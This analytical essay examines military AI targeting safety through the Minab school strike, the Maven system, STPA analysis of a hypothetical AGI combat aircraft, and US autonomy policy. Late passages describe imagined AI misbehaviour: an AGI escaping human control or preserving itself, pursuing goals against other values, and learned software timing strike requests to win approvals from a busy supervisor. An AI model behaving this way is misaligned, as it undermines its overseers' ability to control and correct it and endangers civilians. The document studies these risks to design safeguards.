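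Most of the detail comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN. Bloomberg's account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, draws on interviews with people directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation. CNN relied on three sources familiar with how commanders approved the targets. Many other outlets have retold these two accounts without independently confirming them. The sources may also have reasons to prefer one explanation, since an intelligence official might rather blame commanders, and a commander might rather blame the data or the software.

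American responsibility for the strike is much less doubtful than the details. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators' preliminary findings held the United States responsible. President Trump had suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that anyone could ever say what happened.

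Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168 deaths in total. The use of 168 both as a count of children and as a total may explain part of the disagreement.

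### A record that nobody corrected

In 2013 the school building and the Guard base stood in one compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The dividing walls were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website. In December 2025, two months before the strike, images showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard.

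At least one American analyst noticed the changes by 2019 and wrote a note about them, but in a system with no link to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the main database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

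Accounts differ somewhat on the age of the targeting information. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. CNN's sources said that much of the information on the war's first targets, including the Guard site in Minab, was more than ten years old. An image from before 2016 could have shown a single military compound, in which case even careful study would not have revealed the change. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and play markings that were already visible in 2018, so someone must have missed them or not looked closely.

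Before the war, analysts had thousands of targets to update. According to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting, they started with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and largely finished them before the bombing began. Fixed sites came later, and Aydogan (2026) writes in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that they remained largely unverified.

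That order made sense for protecting American forces, because missile launchers can move within hours, while buildings stay in place. But a building's use can change, and an outdated record then endangers the people inside rather than the attacker. Analysts who ranked records by the threat to their own side were therefore likely to leave this kind of error until last.

The databases flagged old records with a warning that they needed to be checked again. A senior officer had to approve any such target before it went on the strike list. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders set the warnings aside and approved the targets, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency".

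A warning of this kind gave the age of the record but not what had changed at the site. The analyst's note described the change, but the commanders who saw the warnings never received it. The published accounts don't give the number of entries that carried the same warning, but if there were hundreds, it did little to distinguish the school from sites that were still bases. An officer who had seen both the warning and the note would have found the strike much harder to approve.

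### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources and supports military work from targeting to command. Military Times reports that the system classifies targets, recommends weapons and uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a commander can ask for a list of one type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance.

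Centcom wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high-priority target. Staff entered the Minab site in Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The recommendation would have been unremarkable if the building had been a Guard naval facility.

Nothing published shows that an AI system recognised the school in an image, mistook it for a base or decided to attack it. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Those figures have little relevance to Minab, because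 the error there came from a database entry.

The human stages of the targeting process traditionally involve imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now comes between the first intelligence and these stages, so reviewers saw the site only after the software had recommended it. Wood had warned about this sequence. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI.

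The military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

### Pressure from above

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. Staff could have used the time saved to check the records, but the order for so large an assault also left less time to settle the list, so there were more targets and each received less scrutiny. This fits well with Rasmussen's account of work drifting towards the limit of safety, though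 the pressure here was for speed rather than lower costs.

Unlike the Patriot crew in 2003, the planners were not reacting to an attack. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing planned targets is different from rushing a response, especially when a country chooses to start the operation. Staff had only minutes to prepare a list with Maven because of the date and scale that leaders had chosen.

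Leaders had also weakened a layer of control meant to guard against such errors. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. Their staff fell by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten to one. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign.

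Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine.

Such a review is useful because the analyst who proposes a target asks whether the site is military, while a civilian-harm specialist asks who is in and around it. Even a specialist who believed the database would therefore have had a reason to look at recent images of the neighbourhood. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether that would have saved the school. Officials who spoke to Allam thought the programme as a whole would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year.

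The cuts made even a quick check of the targets much slower. At five minutes each, comparing 1,000 target records with recent satellite images would take about 83 hours, which is roughly one working day for ten people and more than ten working days for one. A full review takes far longer, so even the old team could not have studied every target in depth. But a brief look might have been enough for a site with a football pitch and play markings in the yard.

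### Why approval did not correct the error

In Leveson's terms, Centcom's commanders had a goal that excluded striking schools and the power to reject a target, but they lacked an accurate process model of the site. The feedback that could have corrected their model stayed in a separate system. A person approved the strike but relied on the same incorrect record as the software, and an additional approver at that point would have relied on it too.

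Mismatched expectations about Maven removed another chance to correct the error. Some Centcom personnel expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract.

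This resembles the confusion aboard the AWACS in 1994, when two groups each thought the other was watching for unknown aircraft. Palantir had staff, including former senior officers, inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so the two sides could have compared their expectations there. Bloomberg's sources did not know why personnel expected Maven to do this. The older databases marked stale records, so people may have assumed that a newer system drawing on such data would do at least as much. It is not known whether the warnings were visible in Maven.

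The mistake is easy to make because an empty screen can mean either that the software found nothing wrong or that it did not check. A missing IFF reply aboard the *Gettysburg* was similarly ambiguous. Automation bias makes people more likely to assume that the software found nothing wrong, but even without that bias, they would need to know what the software checks to tell which explanation is correct.

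### AI, data or command?

Former military officials gave the simplest explanation in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In Military Times's summary, people maintained the stale data and supplied it to Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, similarly thought the missiles had almost certainly flown to the coordinates they were given. The central point is hard to dispute, because a correct database entry would have kept the school off the list, whatever software Centcom used.

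But old data was a familiar problem. The Decoder reports that some target information in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and that government auditors criticised MIDB's shortcomings in 2020. A commander who knows that the records are unreliable can have doubtful targets rechecked, delay striking them or drop them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected profession that had withered over two decades, which suggests that a commander who asked for more checks might have struggled to find people to do them.

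The arguments against AI concern scale and trust. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what these systems produce, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said that in his experience such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions. AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

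These explanations are more compatible than the public argument suggests. The strike would not have happened without the wrong entry. Maven made it practical to process many entries quickly, and some of its users thought it was checking them. The demand for speed left less time to discover that it wasn't. If CNN's sources are right, however, the commanders' approval of records marked as stale is the hardest part to excuse, because they knew the information was unreliable and could have waited. They did not know that this record concealed a school, so the warnings show only that they accepted a risk.

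### The legal findings

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported on two American strikes from the first day of the war: the Minab strike and one that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the mission's conclusion that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the Minab target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

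The report is not binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court's. The report also concerns a state, while a criminal trial would have to establish what particular people knew and decided. The stale-data warnings could be important evidence in such a trial because they might show that someone knew of the danger.

The duty to verify fits a systems view because it covers what the attacking force as a whole could feasibly have done. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Later disclosures support that argument. The changes were visible in commercial satellite images, an American analyst had recorded them, and civilian-harm reviews had recently been routine. A force that had cut the staff who made such checks could hardly use those cuts to argue that the checks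 were infeasible.

The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report. The administration's usual answer, that the United States does not target civilians, addresses the charge of deliberate killing but not the one about verification. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former head of intelligence at Centcom, said in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. By the officials' own account, the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation, which makes it harder to say which commander that should be.

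### Checks added after the strike

The military normally learns from an attack through a three-stage damage assessment. Analysts finished the first two stages within a week of the strike, and their findings already indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace it, but one of the sources said that the two could have run at the same time. Centcom also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information.

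In 2025 the same agency's third-stage review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim to have destroyed them, which angered the White House. The agency's director later lost his job. Whatever the motive in the Minab case, staff who see that happen may hesitate to report unwelcome results. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay less in whether a person or a machine decides than in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

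Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person.

Whether this restores the missing feedback depends on what information the software can access. If it checks only the records already in Maven, it may find contradictions among them, but it cannot find a note in an unconnected system. A comparison with public maps would be better because it adds information from outside the military's own database. Such a check could identify a school with a website and a painted playground fairly easily, but a clinic that opened last month in an unmarked house would be harder to identify.

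The person who receives an alert also needs the time and authority to act on it. Commanders reportedly had warnings in February and went ahead. A warning that identified a probable school would be harder to dismiss than one that gave only the age of a record, but some officers might still dismiss it under the same pressure and with the same small staff.

The new functions could also make reviewers more dependent on the software, because personnel who already expected Maven to find stale data now have a better reason to expect it. Suppose a list contains 20 wrongly classified sites and human reviewers catch half of them, leaving ten. Software that independently catches 40 per cent would reduce the number to six if the reviewers kept working as before. If they stopped checking because they thought the software had done it, 12 would remain, more than with no software check.

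Centcom cannot tell from the anomalies caught so far how many the software has missed. It could measure this by inserting records with known errors into an exercise and counting how many the software and the reviewers each catch. The exercise could also test whether reviewers do worse once they know that the software is checking. Centcom would also have to agree with Palantir, in writing, on who is responsible for finding the errors the software misses.

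## A future AI combat aircraft analysed before it is built

Investigators in the earlier cases started from a known accident, but designers of a new weapon have none to study. By the time one happens, the basic design may be too expensive to change, as the Army found with Patriot. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) looked for the risks of an unbuilt weapon, an uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the same broad range of intellectual tasks as a person. Two of the researchers, Paul Salmon and Neville Stanton, also worked on the comparison of eight methods using the Uber crash.

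Air forces are already planning simpler aircraft of this kind. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Brown, 2025) describes how the US Air Force set out in the 2010s to build a crewed fighter for the 2020s. By 2022 the plan had become a "family of systems" that emphasised much cheaper, uncrewed autonomous aircraft, and in July 2024 the service paused the crewed fighter. The autonomous aircraft do not need AGI, so people will have to work out how to control groups of them whether or not AGI arrives.

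### What happens if each function fails

The first of the study's two methods, Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes, starts with a work domain analysis, a technique that grew out of Rasmussen's research on how people run industrial plants. The analysis maps a system on five levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. Lines connect each item, or node, to the nodes above that explain why it is there and to the nodes below that make it possible. The analyst then "breaks" one node at a time by asking what would happen if the system did not achieve it or achieved it badly.

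The entries in this table are invented to show the method and do not come from the study.

| Level | Example node | What might follow if it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Protect troops on the ground | Enemy missiles hit the troops |
| Values and priorities | Keep civilian deaths low | The aircraft protects the troops by attacking launchers in crowded streets |
| Functions | Identify targets | The aircraft takes a bus for a launcher |
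| Processes | Detect heat | The aircraft misses vehicles at night |
| Objects | Infrared camera | A cracked lens blurs the image |

An engineer who started with the parts would soon find the risk in the last row. The risk in the second row is harder to find that way, because every part works and the aircraft achieves its purpose. This kind of risk also worried the researchers most. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same aircraft, used only broken nodes. It concluded that the most critical risks come from the AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

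### Knowledge spread across a system

Aviation psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is about to happen. Stanton, Salmon and other researchers apply the term to whole systems. In their account of distributed situation awareness, people and devices each hold part of the knowledge a task requires, and the system works if each gets what it needs from the others in time. No one needs to know everything. The supervisor of a group of aircraft, for example, does not need to know the fuel pressure in each engine as long as something on board is monitoring it.

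This changes what an investigator looks for. In 1994 the en route controller aboard the AWACS knew that the Black Hawks were flying, but the F-15 pilots did not. Asking which message failed to pass between which people is therefore more useful than asking whether "the crew" was aware of the helicopters. But the idea can mislead if it makes stored knowledge sound usable. The analyst's note about the Minab site, for example, never reached the commanders who approved the strike.

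The study's second method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links, looks for failures of this sort in advance. Analysts draw networks of the tasks, the people and devices that carry them out, and the information that passes between them. They break one link at a time and ask what would happen if the information did not get through. For example, an aircraft's camera might show a bus stopping beside a missile launcher. If the link to the supervisor breaks, the supervisor may approve a strike based on an older image. If the link back to the aircraft breaks, a rejection never arrives, and the outcome depends on what the aircraft does when it gets no answer. If the link between two aircraft breaks, both may attack the same launcher, and the second missile may kill people who have come to help the wounded.

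The method produces long lists of risks. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) applied it to an imagined AGI that manages a road network and found 363 risks. Many threatened the network's stated goals, such as safety and efficiency. Others went beyond those goals, including the AGI's removal from human control and its attempts to preserve itself. A total like this partly reflects how detailed the analysts' map is. Ten links that each carry five kinds of information give 50 possible breaks, and the method alone does not show which ones matter.

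### Five kinds of risk

Salmon and colleagues sorted the aircraft's risks into five categories. The examples here are again invented.

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | The AGI does its job badly | It mistakes a bus for a launcher in heavy rain |
| Goal alignment | It pursues a goal at the expense of other things people value | Told to stop every launch, it attacks a launcher parked outside a clinic |
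| Superintelligence | It becomes too capable for people to manage | No officer can follow its plan well enough to object |
| Over-control | Control is too tight somewhere in the system | Officers must approve every turn, so the aircraft cannot dodge a missile |
| Enfeeblement | People lose abilities because they depend on it | After ten years, no squadron can plan a mission without it |

Over-control sometimes occurs in existing aircraft when software restricts the crew too tightly. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their STPA handbook, describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. To stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, its software blocked the reversers until switches registered weight on the wheels. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not register the weight. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and commanded high engine power to stop sooner.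 The power pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it hit a highway embankment.

According to Salmon and colleagues, the ordinary process of designing defence equipment can deal with most of the performance risks. The other four kinds of risk need new controls, which they divide into three groups. Controls on the AGI's developers could include a licence to develop such software. Controls within the AGI could include a built-in limit on the goals it may pursue. Controls in the wider system of people and organisations could include a rule that pilots must regularly plan missions without the AGI.

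The study also describes goal alignment and superintelligence as risks new to conventional safety management. That seems right for superintelligence but too strong for goal alignment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a health-care model that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. The parcel company in the first section, whose bonus encouraged speeding, had a similar problem without any AI. An AGI would also be able to pursue its goal by means that nobody had thought to forbid, and perhaps to resist correction.

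### The limits of an imagined case

Nobody can check these findings against an accident record or a flight test. The list of risks also depends on what the analysts assume about the aircraft. If they assume it is superintelligent, they will find the risks of superintelligence, but this is not evidence of how likely such a machine is.

Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023), in *Summoning the demon?*, applied three methods to the aircraft and reached the same main conclusion as the 2022 paper. The same eight researchers wrote both papers, as well as the 2024 study and the road study. Their agreement adds little support for the conclusion because it may come from shared assumptions. A stronger test would be to give another team the same description of the aircraft and compare the results.

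Kroll and colleagues object to any analysis of risks from hypothetical inventions because it draws attention away from how harm arises in specific, existing systems. The objection has some merit, since an air force's few safety analysts could end up studying superintelligence while a present-day targeting database goes unchecked. But waiting until a system exists is also risky, because faults that testers find late may stay uncorrected, as Patriot's did.

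A middle course is to analyse a design that an air force intends to buy and revise the analysis as the details are settled. The analysis should also cover more than the aircraft. In *Tomorrow's demons*, Salmon reviewed risk studies of emerging technologies and concluded that such studies need to pay more attention to the organisations and societies that will use the technologies.

### STPA in four steps

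STPA, the STAMP procedure for finding hazards before an accident, suits this early stage. Leveson and Thomas write that an analyst can begin with as little as one controller, one command and one controlled process, and then use the results to shape the design. In this illustrative example, six uncrewed aircraft protect troops by attacking enemy missile launchers. One supervisor on the ground oversees all six, and no aircraft may fire without the supervisor's approval.

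The first step is to define the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and designers or operators must be able to influence it. At a nuclear plant, for instance, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, while the wind that carries it towards a city is not, because no engineer controls the wind. For the aircraft:

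- Loss 1: civilians or friendly troops die or suffer injuries.
- Loss 2: the mission fails.
- Hazard 1: an aircraft attacks while civilians or friendly troops are close enough for the weapon to harm them (loss 1).
- Hazard 2: an aircraft leaves a launcher free to fire on the troops (losses 1 and 2).

Leveson and Thomas warn against describing a hazard with the word "unsafe", because it doesn't specify the danger, and against naming a faulty part, because that narrows the search too soon. Negating each hazard gives a safety constraint. An aircraft must not attack while civilians are within the weapon's reach, and it must stop a launcher before the launcher fires. These constraints conflict when a launcher is next to a clinic. STPA reveals the conflict but cannot resolve it, so commanders have to decide which constraint takes priority.

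In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. A commander sets the area, the permitted kinds of target and the number of aircraft. The supervisor approves or rejects requests and can recall an aircraft. The software on each aircraft flies it and releases its weapons. An arrow on the diagram means only that a channel for commands or reports exists, not that anyone will obey the commands or that the reports will be accurate. For each responsibility, the analyst asks what the controller has to know and which report would provide that information. For example, the supervisor has to reject attacks near civilians, so he or she needs a current image of the whole street, not just a close-up of the launcher.

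The third step is to look for ways each command could lead to a hazard. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, applied here to the supervisor's approval.

| Type | Example for the command "approve strike" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The supervisor does not approve a strike on a launcher that is about to fire | 2 |
| Given when it should not be | The supervisor approves a strike while a bus is standing beside the launcher | 1 |
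| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The supervisor approves after the launcher has driven into a market | 1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | An approval stays valid for ten minutes, and civilians arrive in the fifth | 1 |

The fourth type applies only to commands that have a duration. If each approval covered a single immediate shot, the analyst would leave that row empty. For every entry, the analyst records who gives the command and in what circumstances, because a command that was unsafe in all circumstances would be left out of the design. These must be the actual circumstances, not what the controller believes them to be. For example, the table would include "the supervisor approves while a bus is there". The supervisor's belief that the street is empty is a possible cause, which the analyst considers in the next step.

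Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete because a command is either absent or present, and a command that is present can be wrong in itself, wrongly timed or of the wrong length. The types do not cover the particular circumstances of an error, so an analyst may never think of the bus. This helps to explain why STPA shows only weak to moderate reliability in tests even though its categories are complete.

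The software is also a controller, so its command to release a weapon needs the same analysis. In one of the handbook's examples, a US Navy pilot carrying out a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. This happened without any part failing. The corresponding entry for the imagined aircraft would be that the software releases a different weapon from the one the supervisor approved.

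In the fourth step, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur and why a safe command might have no effect. The supervisor might approve a strike beside a bus because the image is a minute old, the software has labelled the street clear, or there is no time to look. A correct rejection might never reach the aircraft because the enemy is jamming the radio. Each explanation leads to a requirement, such as a maximum age for images or a rule that an aircraft that receives no answer must not fire.

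### Six aircraft and one supervisor

Analysts can check with simple arithmetic whether the supervisor has time to look. Suppose each of the six aircraft sends a strike request every two minutes and a proper review takes 30 seconds. The supervisor then receives three requests a minute, which take 90 seconds to review.

A supervisor who reviews each request properly completes two of the three that arrive each minute. After ten minutes, ten requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait five minutes for its turn. By then the launcher may have fired, or civilians may have arrived. To keep up, the supervisor would have to cut each review to 20 seconds or decide every third request unread. Approving those requests would mean 60 unread approvals an hour, while rejecting them would spare civilians but leave launchers free to fire. The table of unsafe control actions lists both the late approvals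 that result from working slowly and the uninformed ones that result from rushing.

The work must not exceed the time available. If *r* requests arrive each minute and each takes half a minute, then 0.5 × *r* must be no more than 1, so *r* can be no more than 2. The resulting constraint is that the supervisor must not receive more than two requests a minute. Leveson and Thomas advise against building a particular solution into a constraint, and this one leaves several open:

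- The commander could assign four aircraft to the supervisor instead of six.
- Each of the six aircraft could send a request no more than once every three minutes.
- Two supervisors could share the six aircraft, which would keep each of them busy for 45 seconds in every minute.

The supervisor can handle two requests a minute only if they arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait before a review begins of 15 seconds with two aircraft and 45 seconds with three. With four, the supervisor has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue tends to keep growing. Real requests would probably bunch together even more, since an enemy who fires one launcher often fires several. Waymo's remote assistants had the same difficulty when a power cut caused many cars to send requests for help at once.

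The limit also creates a new decision, because something has to hold back the surplus requests. If the software on the aircraft does this, it chooses which launchers the supervisor hears about. The analyst therefore returns to the third step and examines "send request" as a separate command. One hazard would be the software holding back the most urgent request while sending a routine one. This limit is different from Ashby's law, which concerns how many different responses a controller has. Even a supervisor with an excellent range of responses would fall behind if requests arrived faster than the supervisor could answer them.

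### Old lessons and new systems

That calculation does not depend on how the AI works. Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that the lessons of engineering disasters apply to AI. Their title combines "area under the curve", a common score for a model's accuracy, with the title of Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticised the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. They argue that in disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of *Challenger*, people knew about the hazard beforehand but did not act on it for social, political or economic reasons. They also apply Leveson's point about components to AI, arguing that a good score on a safety benchmark describes only the model, not the staff, the incentives or the way an organisation buys and approves it.

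One of their cases is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on the plane had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. An air force that moved a proven targeting model from one aircraft to another could make the same mistake, because new sensors, tactics or crews might change how the model behaves.

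Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, puts more weight on what is new. Military AI agents can interpret goals, plan, use tools and coordinate with one another over long periods, and Sahoo links these abilities to six failures of control that existing safety frameworks do not address. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most risk standards for AI date from before today's general-purpose systems. This is compatible with much of what Kroll and colleagues say, because the advice to give safety staff real authority still applies even though a standard written for a narrow image classifier may be out of date.

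Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STPA to classify the ways people could lose control of AI. They go through each part of the control loop, including the controller's rules and process model, the sensors, the actuators and the delays, and identify features of AI that could cause a failure there. For example, when an AI system works much faster than its human controllers, late commands and commands of the wrong length are especially hard to prevent. Engineers can use the classification to look up possible causes of a given failure, and regulators can use it to look up failures that a given feature of AI might cause.

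The classification covers only a human controller and an AI system already in operation. It leaves out groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves, so six aircraft that coordinate their attacks would only partly fit. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods, and they treat its use for AGI as an open question.

The quality of an STPA also depends on who draws the control structure. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city that publishes a register of its algorithms. They chose a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare, and asked eight people from the city's staff, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices, which mediate between residents and the city, to help map the system around it. An STPA based on their maps revealed hazards that the register did not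 show, including wrongful denial of benefits, a gradual decline in the tool's performance and residents' inability to contest a wrong decision.

The study had only eight participants, and none were developers of the tool or people applying for benefits. It shows the value of outside knowledge, but it does not test STPA on a system that learns, because the tool follows written rules taken from the law. For a combat aircraft, such knowledge could come from people who have investigated civilian deaths, since they might think of the bus when the engineers do not.

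### Systems that model their controllers

STPA comes from an engineering tradition in which people specify what each component should do. Engineers train a learned system on data instead of writing its rules, and it may acquire behaviour that nobody intended or can easily explain. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is also true of people, whom safety engineers have long included in their control structures. Employees' thinking is hard to observe, and they know they are being supervised and sometimes deceive their managers. A chief executive can direct an organisation that collectively knows far more than any one person. STPA already allows for disobedience and does not require the analyst to understand a controller's inner workings.

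The comparison has limits. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI may differ in its speed, the scale on which it can deceive and how intensely training pushes it towards a goal. Leveson and Thomas also write that a controller typically has better capability or information than the level below for judging what that level does. A chief executive who lacks much of the staff's knowledge can hire auditors about as clever as the staff, but the supervisor of a superintelligent aircraft might have no such help.

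Software that learns to predict its supervisor creates a more specific problem. Suppose the supervisor rejects half of all doubtful requests when nothing else is waiting, but only one in ten when the queue is long. If training rewards completed strikes, the software could learn to send doubtful requests at busy moments, raising their approval rate from 50 to 90 per cent. It could learn this from the pattern in its training data alone, without understanding deception or intending to deceive anyone.

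In this example, every request could be accurate and arrive without delay. An analyst who treats the requests as feedback and checks for missing, late or wrong reports would then find no problem. Leveson and Thomas say that labelling a command as feedback usually does little harm, because a later step will examine the same channel. That may not hold here, because the danger comes from the system's purpose in timing its requests. They describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, so a system that times its requests to win approval is exercising some control over the supervisor.

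The analyst can adapt the method by drawing a second loop, in which the software is the controller and the supervisor is the process it controls, and applying the four types of unsafe control action to the software's requests. This would identify unsafe actions such as "the software sends a doubtful request while others are waiting". One remedy would be a separate, simple program that releases requests to the supervisor in an order the aircraft cannot influence. Another would be for the commander to insert test requests with known answers and check whether the supervisor's judgement changes with the length of the queue.

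The third step examines only the commands on the diagram, but a capable system with access to other software might find a way to act that the diagram does not show. Analysts can reduce this risk by deciding what the aircraft must be physically unable to do. For example, the weapons could have an electronic lock that opens only when it receives a coded approval from the ground, whatever the learned software does. The lock would enforce the rule that someone must approve each strike, but it could not detect whether that person had looked at the street or whether the software had influenced the decision. Analysts would also need to repeat the analysis after each retraining, since the software's behaviour may change while the diagram stays the same.

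STPA is therefore better suited to designing the arrangements around a learned system than to predicting what the system will do. Those arrangements could prevent a good deal of harm in an aircraft with present-day AI, as the limit on requests shows. If the AI were superintelligent, the analyst might find no arrangement that enforces the constraints. Barrett and colleagues consider that a useful result too, because the designers would then know not to build the aircraft.

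## Rules on human control of autonomous weapons

A safety constraint is binding only once someone with authority adopts it. For autonomous weapons, two sets of rules could make such constraints binding. One is the US Department of Defense's own policy, Directive 3000.09. The other is the set of common rules that governments have been discussing for more than a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. An analyst reading either set as a control structure asks who must enforce each limit, what they will know at the time and what they have the power to stop.

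### The American directive

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its original aim, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. It listed causes of failure beyond faulty software, including human error, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks.

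The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Its main controls are these:

| When | Control | Who enforces it | What they have to go on | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The proposed design and the plans for testing it | The programme |
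| Before deployment | Realistic testing | The armed service and its testers | Performance against an enemy who adapts | Approval, if the results are poor |
| Before deployment | Second senior review, with a legal review | A similar panel, advised by lawyers | Test results, training plans and intended uses | Deployment |
| Before an attack | Decision to use the weapon | The commander and operator | Training, intelligence and the rules of engagement | Activation |
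| During an attack | Clear display and a way to switch functions off | The operator | What the weapon reports about itself | The weapon, if a signal can reach it |
| During an attack | Limits on time and area | The weapon's own software | Its sensors and settings | The attack, by ending it or asking the operator |

Most of these controls act before anyone activates the weapon. After that, civilians depend on limits built into the weapon and on an operator who may have no link to it. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay on the American position, interprets the standard to mean that people must be able to intervene and override the system when necessary. The directive is looser, because it treats weapons that an operator can override as only one class of autonomous weapon. A weapon that nobody can recall may therefore still comply.

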